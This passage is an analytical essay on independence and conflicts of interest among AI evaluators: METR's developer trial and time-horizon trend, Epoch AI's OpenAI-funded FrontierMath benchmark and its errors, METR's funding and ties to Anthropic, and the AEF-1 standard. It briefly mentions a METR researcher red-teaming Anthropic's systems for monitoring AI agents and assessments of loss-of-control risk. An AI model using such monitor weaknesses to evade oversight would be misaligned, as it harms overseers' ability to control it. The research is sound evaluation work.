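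METR's experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested the tools of early 2025, before models could take on jobs lasting many hours, and METR ran into serious trouble when it tried to continue the work. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), one problem was selection, as developers kept some work out of the experiment because they expected AI to speed it up. If AI would shorten five of ten issues by 40% and the other five not at all, the average saving is 20%. If the developer holds back three of the issues that AI would shorten, the average for the remaining seven drops to about 11%.

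Many developers had also begun running several AI agents at once. A developer who needs an hour per issue without AI might use it to work on three issues in parallel and finish them all in 90 minutes. Timing each issue separately would make AI look 50% slower, although the developer did three hours' work in half the time.

Both problems make AI look less useful than it is, so METR's later work gives no good reason to think AI still slows experienced developers, and some reason to think a trial of the old kind would miss a speed-up. METR responded to the problems by changing its study design and exploring other methods, such as using software to analyse transcripts of coding sessions.

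METR found real faults in a method that had produced an unwelcome answer. People recheck surprising results more readily than expected ones, as the programming-test experiment showed. But METR has also corrected errors in the other direction, including the curve-fitting mistake that had lengthened recent models' horizons.

The trial still matters for forecasting because its participants misjudged how much AI helped them. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved away from relying on METR's time horizon alone, partly because nobody knows what horizon would correspond to fully automated coding. The measure they now favour is "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and the method estimates how long that gain takes to double and extends the trend. Much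 of the evidence for uplift comes from engineers' self-reports. In METR's trial, participants' expectations of how much AI would help them were wrong by 43 percentage points, and the November update acknowledges that self-reports may be too optimistic.

### Results that nobody sees

METR has published other results that make AI look weaker, most recently that models did poorly at designing evaluations. The more likely it is that a group that suppresses results would have published these anyway, the less they should reassure outsiders.

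Suppose a reader thinks a group is equally likely to publish all of its unwelcome results or only 30% of them. An unwelcome result is 3.3 times as likely to be published if the group publishes them all, so seeing one raises the reader's confidence that it does from 50% to 77%. Seeing a second, unrelated one raises it to 92%.

But a group that hides results might still publish those that do it little harm or make it look fair-minded, and hold back only the one or two that would undermine its main chart. If such a group would have published 80% of unwelcome results of the kind outsiders have seen, two of them raise to only 61% the reader's confidence that the group isn't hiding results. The developer trial did not contradict the time-horizon trend, because the trial measured people working with AI and the chart measures AI working alone. METR would give stronger evidence of openness by publishing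 a finding that its own doubling time is too short for work people actually do.

Outsiders also don't know how many evaluations METR has started. Publishing two unwelcome results would be strong evidence of openness if METR had started only two evaluations, but a serious failure of openness if it had started ten and published only those two. Medical researchers address this problem by registering trials before they begin, so that anyone can see which ones never reported results. An evaluator could keep a similar public log of the models and tasks it tests, with a date for each and a reason for every result it does not release.

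A log would not solve everything, because the evaluator does not always decide what to withhold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR kept the right to disclose that it had done so.

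## Epoch AI, FrontierMath and OpenAI's funding

Developers can restrict what an evaluator says about its funding, as well as what it publishes about their models. When Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, its contract with OpenAI limited what it could say about who was paying. Most of the terms later became public, so outsiders know more about this conflict of interest than about most others in the field.

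### The undisclosed sponsor

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for it, and Epoch AI kept the problems secret so that developers could not train models on them. The best models at the time solved no more than 2%. Epoch AI did not mention that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, which form the core of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the contract required OpenAI's permission before Epoch AI could publicly reveal OpenAI's role. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November launch, but received it only ahead of 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model.

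That day OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, against 2.0% for the best earlier model. Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI did not yet explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.

In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor complained on LessWrong that nobody had told the contributing mathematicians about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure (Meyer, *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, 2025). Carina Hong, a Stanford doctoral student, wrote that six significant contributors had told her they did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access, and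 that most were not sure they would have taken part had they known (TechCrunch, *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI*, 2025). Her account is second-hand, but Epoch AI does not dispute that many contributors were unaware.

The contract explains why Epoch AI did not disclose OpenAI's funding publicly, but Epoch AI concedes that it was free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, says it was a mistake to disclose OpenAI's funding only to contributors who explicitly asked.

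### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI owns the 300 problems, as is usual with commissioned work. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Epoch AI agreed to give OpenAI the questions but not the solutions for the held-back set of 50 problems.

That safeguard did not exist when OpenAI announced its score. Besiroglu wrote in January as though the held-back set was already in place, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said the team was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was accurate, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until the team had tested o3 on the held-back problems.

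OpenAI agreed only verbally not to train on FrontierMath. Nat McAleese of OpenAI later said that the company had downloaded the problems long after freezing o3's training data, and had looked at the results only after choosing the final version. The user bruce collected his statements on the Effective Altruism Forum. If they are accurate, OpenAI neither trained o3 on the problems nor used them to choose between versions of it, but outsiders cannot check the statements.

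The second possibility matters because a promise not to train on the problems does not exclude it. Suppose a company tests ten equally able versions of a model on 180 problems, and each version has a 25% chance of solving any given problem. The best of the ten will score about 30% on average, by luck. A company that has the problems can pick that version, while rivals have to wait for Epoch AI to test whatever they release.

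Epoch AI published a partial check in 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. By then FrontierMath had four difficulty tiers. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4, which OpenAI also commissioned, is research-level mathematics. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| | Private problems | Questions OpenAI could see | Solutions OpenAI could see | Score where OpenAI had solutions | Score on the rest |
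|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 25% | 55% |

On Tiers 1 to 3, the model did better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, which is the pattern a leak would produce, but on Tier 4 it did worse on them. Neither difference is statistically significant. Chance would produce a gap like the one on Tiers 1 to 3 about one time in six, and with only 53 held-back problems, a leak would have to raise the score by about 15 points to be detectable. Large-scale cheating is therefore unlikely, but the check could easily miss a small advantage.

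### Two scores for o3

Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 on FrontierMath in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. According to Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25 percent, independent test says try 10* (2025), the public model was tuned for chat and product use and was a different version from the one that scored 25%. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had also said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used far more computing power on each question.

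Epoch AI suggests in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that the two scores may differ because OpenAI used better supporting software or more computing power, or because it tested o3 on 180 problems while Epoch AI used 290. The different problem sets cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the larger set included all 180 and o3 had failed every additional problem, it would still have scored about 16%.

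OpenAI's smaller o3-mini showed a similar gap, scoring 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch AI's. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer pointed out that OpenAI had announced two scores for each model, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. He was fairly sure that the public could not get the higher performance.

Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" in January. The April result partly supports him, because the widely reported score came from a setup that customers could not use. But OpenAI had also published the lower score, which makes an attempt to hide it unlikely. Even 10% was about five times the previous best, though the comparison is rough because Epoch AI had changed its testing code since the earlier scores.

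Epoch AI published a figure less than half the headline claim of its sponsor, OpenAI. This is some evidence of Epoch AI's independence, since a group trying to please OpenAI would have had reason to avoid publishing it.

The case shows undisclosed funding and unequal access, but not that anyone chose problems to favor OpenAI's models. OpenAI's earlier models had scored as badly as Google's, and most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI was the sponsor, so they could hardly have tailored their work to it. However, OpenAI provided technical expertise as well as money, and it is unclear how much this influenced the design.

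A more plausible bias affects all developers' models alike. FrontierMath asks for answers that a program can check, such as a whole number, rather than proofs. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, by a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, argues that such problems often need less creativity. The medallist knew of no recent olympiad problem that o3-mini could solve, although the model scored 32% on FrontierMath. Glazer had expected a model scoring 25% to do very well at the olympiad. Models have improved greatly since then, but the mismatch shows that even a benchmark's makers can misread a striking score.

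### Errors in the problems

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. On 12 June it released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. That left 338 of the original 350.

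Correcting the errors raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The errors had made AI look weaker at mathematics, and there is no sign that they favoured OpenAI. Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, led the corrected benchmark with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4.

The errors may also have misled Epoch AI's own analysts. In October 2025 they estimated that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models available then, which had together solved 57% of the problems at least once. The later audit found errors in 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, so about 57% were sound. The match could be a coincidence, because models can sometimes give the expected answer to a faulty problem. Still, errors in the benchmark probably explain why some of the problems seemed to be beyond the models'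 reach.

Comparing the old scores directly with the new ones overstates progress. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old Tier 4, and about three months later Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the new one. But 19 of the old tier's 50 problems had errors. If models could not get credit for any of those, the highest possible score was 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro had solved about 60% of the sound problems. On that assumption, only a little over half of the 50-point increase was real.

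An earlier change probably steepened the trend as well. In November 2025 Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text on each problem, because newer models kept running out. It then retested only a selection of recent, strong models, so older models kept their scores from the smaller allowance. Retesting only some models saved money and may have made little difference, since weaker models probably ran out less often, but any effect would have favored the newer ones.

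In September 2026 OpenAI reported 97.6% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra and presented the benchmark as saturated, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Two of the 43 problems are public, so the score corresponds to 40 of the remaining 41.

Epoch AI had just released a harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which a model must prove or disprove in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. The design avoids much of what went wrong in 2024. The problems come from a public website and have no known solutions for a company to see. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who is not on Epoch AI's staff, chose them.

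### New rules and paying clients

Sevilla acknowledged in 2025 that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in FrontierMath results for its models. He promised that Epoch AI would own its future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access, tell every contributor about the funding, and name the funders at release. Tier 4 came out the following month under the older arrangement with OpenAI, as he had said it would.

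Epoch AI now discloses much more. Its FrontierMath pages carry a notice of OpenAI's funding and access, and its post on GPT-5.4 gave the exact number of problems OpenAI could see. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, paid for tests of Grok 4, Epoch AI disclosed the payment and said it had signed no confidentiality agreement. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4. Connection failures affected eight of the 48 attempts, and Epoch AI generally counted those as wrong, which did not favour xAI. In *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, an Epoch AI researcher also called some of xAI's own charts misleading.

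Two corrections in January 2026 are more ambiguous. Epoch AI found a grading mistake in one Tier 4 problem and a faulty question in another, and only OpenAI's models gained from the fixes. That could suggest favouritism, but Epoch AI had retested the faulty question on every model scoring above 10%, and OpenAI had the strongest mathematical model at the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* put GPT-5.2 Pro at 31% on Tier 4, compared with 19% for Google's best model. Outsiders can only raise the question of favouritism because there is a public record of the changes.

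Most of Epoch AI's money comes from donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $47.8 million in grants since 2022 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main backers invested in Anthropic. This includes $22.7 million given in October 2026. Other listed donations with stated amounts come to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving supplied about 96% of the stated total. The list leaves out donations below $70,000.

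Epoch AI names its clients but not what they paid. It lists OpenAI three times, for developing FrontierMath, for the 2026 audit of the benchmark's problems, and for software to check answers to a set of open problems. Google DeepMind and xAI commissioned model evaluations, and Anthropic worked with Epoch AI on a small pilot benchmark. The list also includes METR, for a 2025 software engineering benchmark, so the two best-known groups measuring AI progress have some ties. Without the amounts, outsiders cannot tell how much losing OpenAI would hurt Epoch AI. The grants suggest that it could survive the loss, unlike the Gujarat auditors, who depended on the plants they inspected.

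Epoch AI says it prefers projects with public results and, before taking on a partner, asks whether it will have full editorial independence. It charges at least as much as industry consultants and spends the profits on its public research. These rules are sensible, but Epoch AI enforces them itself.

Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI companies. It explains that gains would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. The investment gives it a financial interest in AI doing well, and its publications help investors judge how well AI is doing. One research institute probably has little influence on share prices, but Epoch AI could eliminate this interest by selling the shares.

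### The same group's index and forecasts

Besides FrontierMath, Epoch AI publishes forecasts and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In 2025 Sevilla listed research on combining benchmarks among the work Epoch AI had done with partners, but did not name the partner.

Combining many tests should dilute any one sponsor's influence, because outsiders built most of the benchmarks that AI researchers use. But the weight given to each test can still affect the ranking. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the overall index in September 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. Claude led 167 to 164 on software engineering, while Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, so an index with more weight on software could have put Anthropic first. Epoch AI published all of these scores together and put Astra's weaker software result in the headline.

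Epoch AI's forecasts depend more directly on its measurements. It organised a competition in which teams of mathematicians attempted FrontierMath problems, to compare AI with people, and its *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* predicted that AI would "probably soon" be superhuman on the benchmark. After adjusting for difficulty, its author estimated the human score at about 30% for an average team, or 52% if the teams' attempts were pooled. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 would count as superhuman by the first standard but not by the second. The author doubted the adjustment, because the same method would have given OpenAI's o4-mini about 37% when it had scored 19%. Epoch AI had chosen the problems, set the human standard, tested the models and made the prediction, so readers relied mainly on its researcher to be candid about weaknesses in the comparison.

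Other people's forecasts can also depend on Epoch AI's decisions. In May 2026, traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gave a 4% chance that the best Tier 4 score would reach 90% by the end of the year. Under the rules of Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, the question would resolve on an updated version if Epoch AI released one of comparable difficulty. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% may reflect remarkable progress that the traders failed to foresee. But if the 19 faulty problems were impossible to get right, no model could have scored above 62% on the old version, so no score could have reached 90% until Epoch AI corrected the problems.

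## METR's funders, personal ties and conflict-of-interest rules

Unlike Epoch AI, METR takes no payment from AI developers. A post claiming that METR's funding depends on Anthropic's success still drew millions of views in September 2026.

### Where METR's money comes from

METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in December 2023, according to its *Updates*. Its first large grant came in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes about $38 million for a joint effort with the research institute RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR.

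On 14 August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, roughly four times its Audacious Project funding. The Protos article *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles this to $142 million a year, which probably overstates METR's annual income because commitments can cover several years. If donors pay the $71 million over three years, that is about $24 million a year.

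METR became better known over the same two years, so its chart may have helped it raise the money, but growing alarm about AI could explain the increase just as well. METR says the new money will pay for, among other things, tracking recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI. Donors who fund that work presumably expect METR to find some recursive self-improvement, and METR might find it awkward to report none.

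METR's named donors include general-purpose foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Another is Longview Philanthropy, which is part of effective altruism, a charitable movement that gives heavily to reduce the risks of advanced AI. METR does not publish how much each donor gives, so outsiders cannot tell whether it relies mainly on donors who already fear AI. That matters for judging whether its funding could favour findings of a faster trend.

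Some of METR's money comes from governments. The UK's AI Security Institute is both a donor and a partner, and METR earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk that people lose control of AI.

AI developers give METR what it calls "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text that companies charge for when someone uses their models). METR lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the providers. It uses the tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, and does not state what they would cost. With $71 million in new commitments, it could probably afford to buy them. But it could not buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refused, so it needs developers' goodwill mainly for that access.

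METR also refuses donations from employees of companies that build the most advanced models, or at their direction. The published wording does not mention investors, so someone who owns a large stake in Anthropic but does not work there could apparently donate.

METR sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes funding and relationships with developers among the subjects covered. There are ordinary reasons for this, since donors may want privacy and developers want to protect their plans. But it means METR decides which of its ties outsiders learn about, so they may not see everything relevant.

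METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its early pilots with developers were all under non-disclosure agreements, and that it had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It asked people not to describe it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. METR now publishes reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, so it has become more independent in what it can disclose, even as it has moved closer to the companies in other ways.

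METR's appeal to donors, *Why donate?*, gives some evidence of what METR thinks they value. The first achievement it lists is the seven-month doubling time, which METR calls central to forecasts of when AI will transform the world. The time horizon is evidently useful for raising money. But METR also tells donors about its randomised trial, and highlights the finding that experienced developers overestimate how much AI tools help them. METR would probably have left that out if it believed its donors wanted only evidence of rapid progress.

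### The claim about Anthropic shares

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with staff-like access, and gave METR as an example. Days later Bass (2026), a Substack writer, argued on X that METR could not assess Anthropic independently. Bass claimed that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares, by then worth more than $7.7 billion, into the Good Ventures Foundation, and that this foundation overwhelmingly funds METR and many related groups. Bass concluded that METR could not afford to harm Anthropic and was in effect "on Anthropic's payroll". Protos reported the accusation without evaluating whether it was true.

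Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Moskovitz has said the shares are "entirely in our foundation" and that he does not benefit from them personally.

Bass overstates how certain the stake's value is. Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million in 2025 and later put it at up to 0.8% of Anthropic. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, and 0.8% of that is $7.7 billion. Bass wrote "more than $7.7 billion", but the Forbes estimate supports at most that amount. If Anthropic has issued new shares since the donation, the stake is probably now a smaller percentage of the company.

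Bass also claims that the shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. This may be true, but the foundation's latest available tax filing does not establish it. The filing shows $10.1 billion in assets and groups private holdings without naming Anthropic. If that total counted the shares at $500 million and they are now worth $7.7 billion, they make up about 45% of the portfolio, assuming nothing else has changed. At $7.7 billion, they would be a majority only if the filing had already valued them at more than about $2.4 billion, or if the other assets have shrunk.

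The foundation's money reaches other nonprofits largely through Coefficient Giving, which supplies most of Epoch AI's funding. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that the shares did not literally go to it. Coefficient Giving is legally separate from Good Ventures, its founding partner, so Berger's reply is accurate about who owns the shares. But it does not settle whether Coefficient Giving would have less to give if the shares lost value.

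The evidence is weakest on whether this money reaches METR. METR's list of donors names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, seems to have recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center in 2022, before METR separated from it. The list is incomplete, since it ends with "many others", and pooled funds can carry money from donors it does not name. An indirect link is possible, but the list does not support the claim that Good Ventures is METR's overwhelming funder.

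Even if the funding link were real, METR's survival would not depend on Anthropic's. Suppose Good Ventures has $17.8 billion including the Anthropic shares, and cuts its grants by 43% because the shares become worthless. If METR got a fifth of its money through this route, it would lose about 9% of its income. Epoch AI gets about 96% of its listed donations from Coefficient Giving, and would lose about 41% of them if Coefficient Giving passed on the whole cut. Bass's argument therefore fits Epoch AI considerably better than METR, although his accusation is about METR.

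It also fits the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism better. Bass says the same donors pay for stories that make AI look frightening and for the evaluators who then appear to be the solution. Coefficient Giving's records show $3.7 million in grants to Tarbell, and Tarbell acknowledges that most of its funding as of 2025 came from Coefficient Giving. Tarbell says donors do not control its reporting.

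METR gives its general answer to such charges in its conflict policy. Protos quotes METR's statements there that it has never received payment for assessments that identify a company, and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". Without payment, "payroll" is the wrong word, but METR could still be indirectly dependent in the way Bass describes.

Bass's theory predicts that METR will go easy on Anthropic, but METR's published work gives some evidence against this. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this. In March a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring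 its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. That is weaker evidence than the review, because a company benefits from learning about its vulnerabilities before somebody exploits them, whereas in the review METR publicly disputed Anthropic's case that its model was safe.

### Friendships, offices and former jobs

METR's personal ties are better documented than the financial one, largely because METR discloses them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also said it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff.

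Gyges praises METR's candour but argues that the disclosure understates the problem. Auditing rules would generally treat an accountant as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people whose accounts they were checking. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if the same rules applied to it.

The article also argues that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. These objections don't depend on personal ties between the two organizations. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank cannot simply dismiss its supervisor.

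In October, METR began working more closely with Anthropic. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers received the same kind of access to internal systems as Anthropic's own employees. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six of them work in Anthropic's offices on equipment Anthropic supplies, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. The desks and laptops cost little, but people who share an office for weeks may come to share assumptions. They may also learn things that outsiders could not.

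People also move between the organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces these moves among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of groups that test AI systems. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is METR's former chief operating officer, sits on its board and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute before starting the evaluator Guidelight.

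A former job can create a conflict of interest without producing bias. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI and other companies. He also pointed out a weakness in METR's evidence for a recent acceleration, a criticism that a developer eager to look impressive would be unlikely to welcome.

### Independence as outsiders would see it

Bak-Coleman argues that nobody can declare themselves independent and that no absolute measure of independence exists. In his view, independence depends on whether a reasonable outside observer would see the evaluator as free from undue influence. He finds a test based on the same idea in METR's conflict policy, under which staff must write down the full details of any potential conflict, imagine publishing them, and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially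 less trust in the assessment.

He answers with a comparison to the oil industry. He doubts that many people would call an evaluator named Cleaner Futures independent if it evaluated BP and Shell and its donor was a charity linked to their investors. He expects readers to object that the billionaires gave their shares to charity or that former employees sold theirs, and replies that his concern is the structure, not anyone's intentions.

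This is a sensible standard for deciding whether the public can rely on an evaluator, but it does not measure bias. If millions of people believe a false claim about METR's donors, METR loses credibility even though its measurements are no worse. METR's standard is less vulnerable to this problem than a simple test of perception, because its imaginary outsider knows the full details. Even informed outsiders may disagree, though, since someone worried mainly about corporate power will focus on the free tokens and someone who thinks AI risk is exaggerated will focus on the donors from effective altruism.

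METR also has to guess what outsiders would think, and people who work among friends from AI companies may guess badly. It could test the guess cheaply by showing an assessment to two random groups of readers, giving only one group the list of conflicts, and comparing how much each group trusts the result.

### The rules METR follows

The AI Evaluator Forum has published a more detailed set of rules, AEF-1, which is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR was among the first to use the standard, in the Frontier Risk Report.

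Under AEF-1, the company under assessment must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must clearly disclose relevant conflicts. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a public letter signed by more than 100 people, asks for more. It says evaluators should keep full editorial control, accept no reward that depends on their findings, and have no other significant commercial business with the developers that host them.

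Journals, medical bodies and universities have different conflict-of-interest rules. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they arose within 48 months before an author submits a paper. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let a doctor with ties to a company discuss a rival's drug, but not vote on the recommendation. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) requires staff to avoid or mitigate financial conflicts that are "real or perceived", which is close to Bak-Coleman's standard.

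A journal or university also has someone other than the researcher who can enforce the rules, but when an evaluator fills in its own checklist, no one else can enforce them unless readers notice a wrong answer.

None of these rules was designed for trend measures. METR's test and the main questions in AEF-1 concern assessments of particular companies or systems, where the obvious worry is that the evaluator will be too lenient. A doubling time covers many companies' models at once, and the worry is that a donor, a journalist or the group itself prefers a steep trend. An evaluator could meet every item in the AEF-1 checklist and still have a strong interest in finding a striking trend.

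### The gaps Bak-Coleman alleges

After Bak-Coleman's article appeared, people involved in the forum pointed him to AEF-1. He replied with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which argues that the standard has serious loopholes. He notes that nearly all of the standard's 39 references concern AI, about a third cite the forum's own members, and none engages with the large literature on conflicts of interest.

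Bak-Coleman illustrates the loopholes in the AEF-1 checklist with an invented founder who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation group. His father, who invested in the company, also funds the group through his charity. While the founder is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He worries that he would lose the job and any future evaluations if he wrote a harsh report, so he writes a favorable one. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in the checklist would catch any of this.

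The clearest gap concerns employment. One checklist question covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, so an evaluator who left last month or is about to join can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman's examples include Cunningham and a METR assessor who was discussing a job with Anthropic while evaluating it. He also names Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o.

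A 48-month rule would require evaluators to disclose all such past work. This would do the field little harm, because *PNAS* requires disclosure but does not bar authors from publishing. A ban on recent employees would do far more harm, since few people can do evaluation work and many of them have worked for developers.

AEF-1 does not expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire became an embedded assessor at OpenAI in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would let it continue the work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. An evaluator with a financial tie to one developer might also prefer that developer's models to lead a trend chart, even if it had no interest in the overall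 slope.

Bass also argues that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This is the part of his accusation that better rules could help settle. If METR published each large donor's name, the amount given, and any significant holding in an AI developer, outsiders would not have to piece together these links from news reports and tax filings. The rule could cost METR money, because some donors might then give elsewhere.

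Future access is harder to regulate. Evaluators know a developer can decline to invite them back, so it can influence them without making threats. The forum's letter calls for protection from retaliation, such as lawsuits and loss of funding, but that protection would not oblige a developer to renew an evaluator's access. A law could require renewal, or developers could agree in advance to accept an evaluator for several years, whatever it found. The Gujarat reform included assigning auditors by lottery for a similar reason.

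A partial defence of AEF-1 is that it has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which could cover every tie in Bak-Coleman's story. METR disclosed the job discussions, which suggests that a general requirement can work even when the specific question misses the problem. But it works only if evaluators recognise their own conflicts. As Thompson points out, people do not always know their motives, which is a good reason to ask specific questions as well.

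### Which way each tie pushes

These ties could bias METR's results in different directions, and a single tie can favor a steeper capability trend but a weaker finding of danger, or the reverse.

| Tie | Likely pull on a capability trend | Likely pull on findings of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Donors worried about AI | Faster | More alarming |
| Developers' tokens and access | Usually faster | More reassuring |
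| Donors holding Anthropic shares | Faster, with Claude ahead | More reassuring about Anthropic |
| Friends and job prospects at developers | Faster, if staff share the companies' expectations | More reassuring |
| Government money | Unclear | Slightly more alarming, if officials want grounds to regulate |

The directions in the table are inferences from what each party would plausibly want, and any of them could be wrong. For example, friends who work at developers may expect fast progress because they have seen unreleased models, and listening to them would then improve a forecast.

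Developers can also switch from wanting high capability measurements to wanting low ones. METR prototyped an approach in which companies strengthen their safeguards as measured capabilities rise, and many have since adopted policies built on that idea. If a company had to add costly security once its model could work alone for 40 hours, it would enjoy advertising 30 hours but would rather measure 39 than 41. It could therefore prefer a steep trend for years and then a low reading on one particular model.

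METR has some protection against bias in its findings of danger, because worried donors and AI developers push it in opposite directions. An evaluator that softened a report to please Anthropic would risk losing the donors who pay for its independence. METR has less protection against overstating the capability trend, because most of the interests in the table would accept a faster trend, and few of its funders or partners have an obvious reason to complain if the trend is too steep. Its supporters therefore have little incentive to check for that error, which leaves the job to critics such as Witkin and Naam.

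Outsiders could partly test whether ties to Anthropic influenced the time horizon. If those ties did, Claude models would do better against OpenAI's on METR's chart than on similar tests by groups with no such ties. Outsiders could compare many pairs of models this way, much as Strobl and Xia compared credit ratings from two agencies. Epoch AI's benchmarks would be a poor choice for the comparison, because Epoch AI has received far more documented money from Coefficient Giving than METR has. The comparison also could not detect a bias that made every developer's models look better, and that kind of bias alone could make the overall trend look faster.

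## AI developers that measure and forecast their own research speed-up

AI developers also publish figures on how much their models speed up the developers' own research. They design these measures, choose the data, do the analysis and sell the product that the results describe. Outsiders can't easily make the measurements themselves, because much of the evidence comes from unreleased models, internal code and staff time. Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that only evidence from inside AI companies can.

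### Claude's share of the work and OpenAI's research intern

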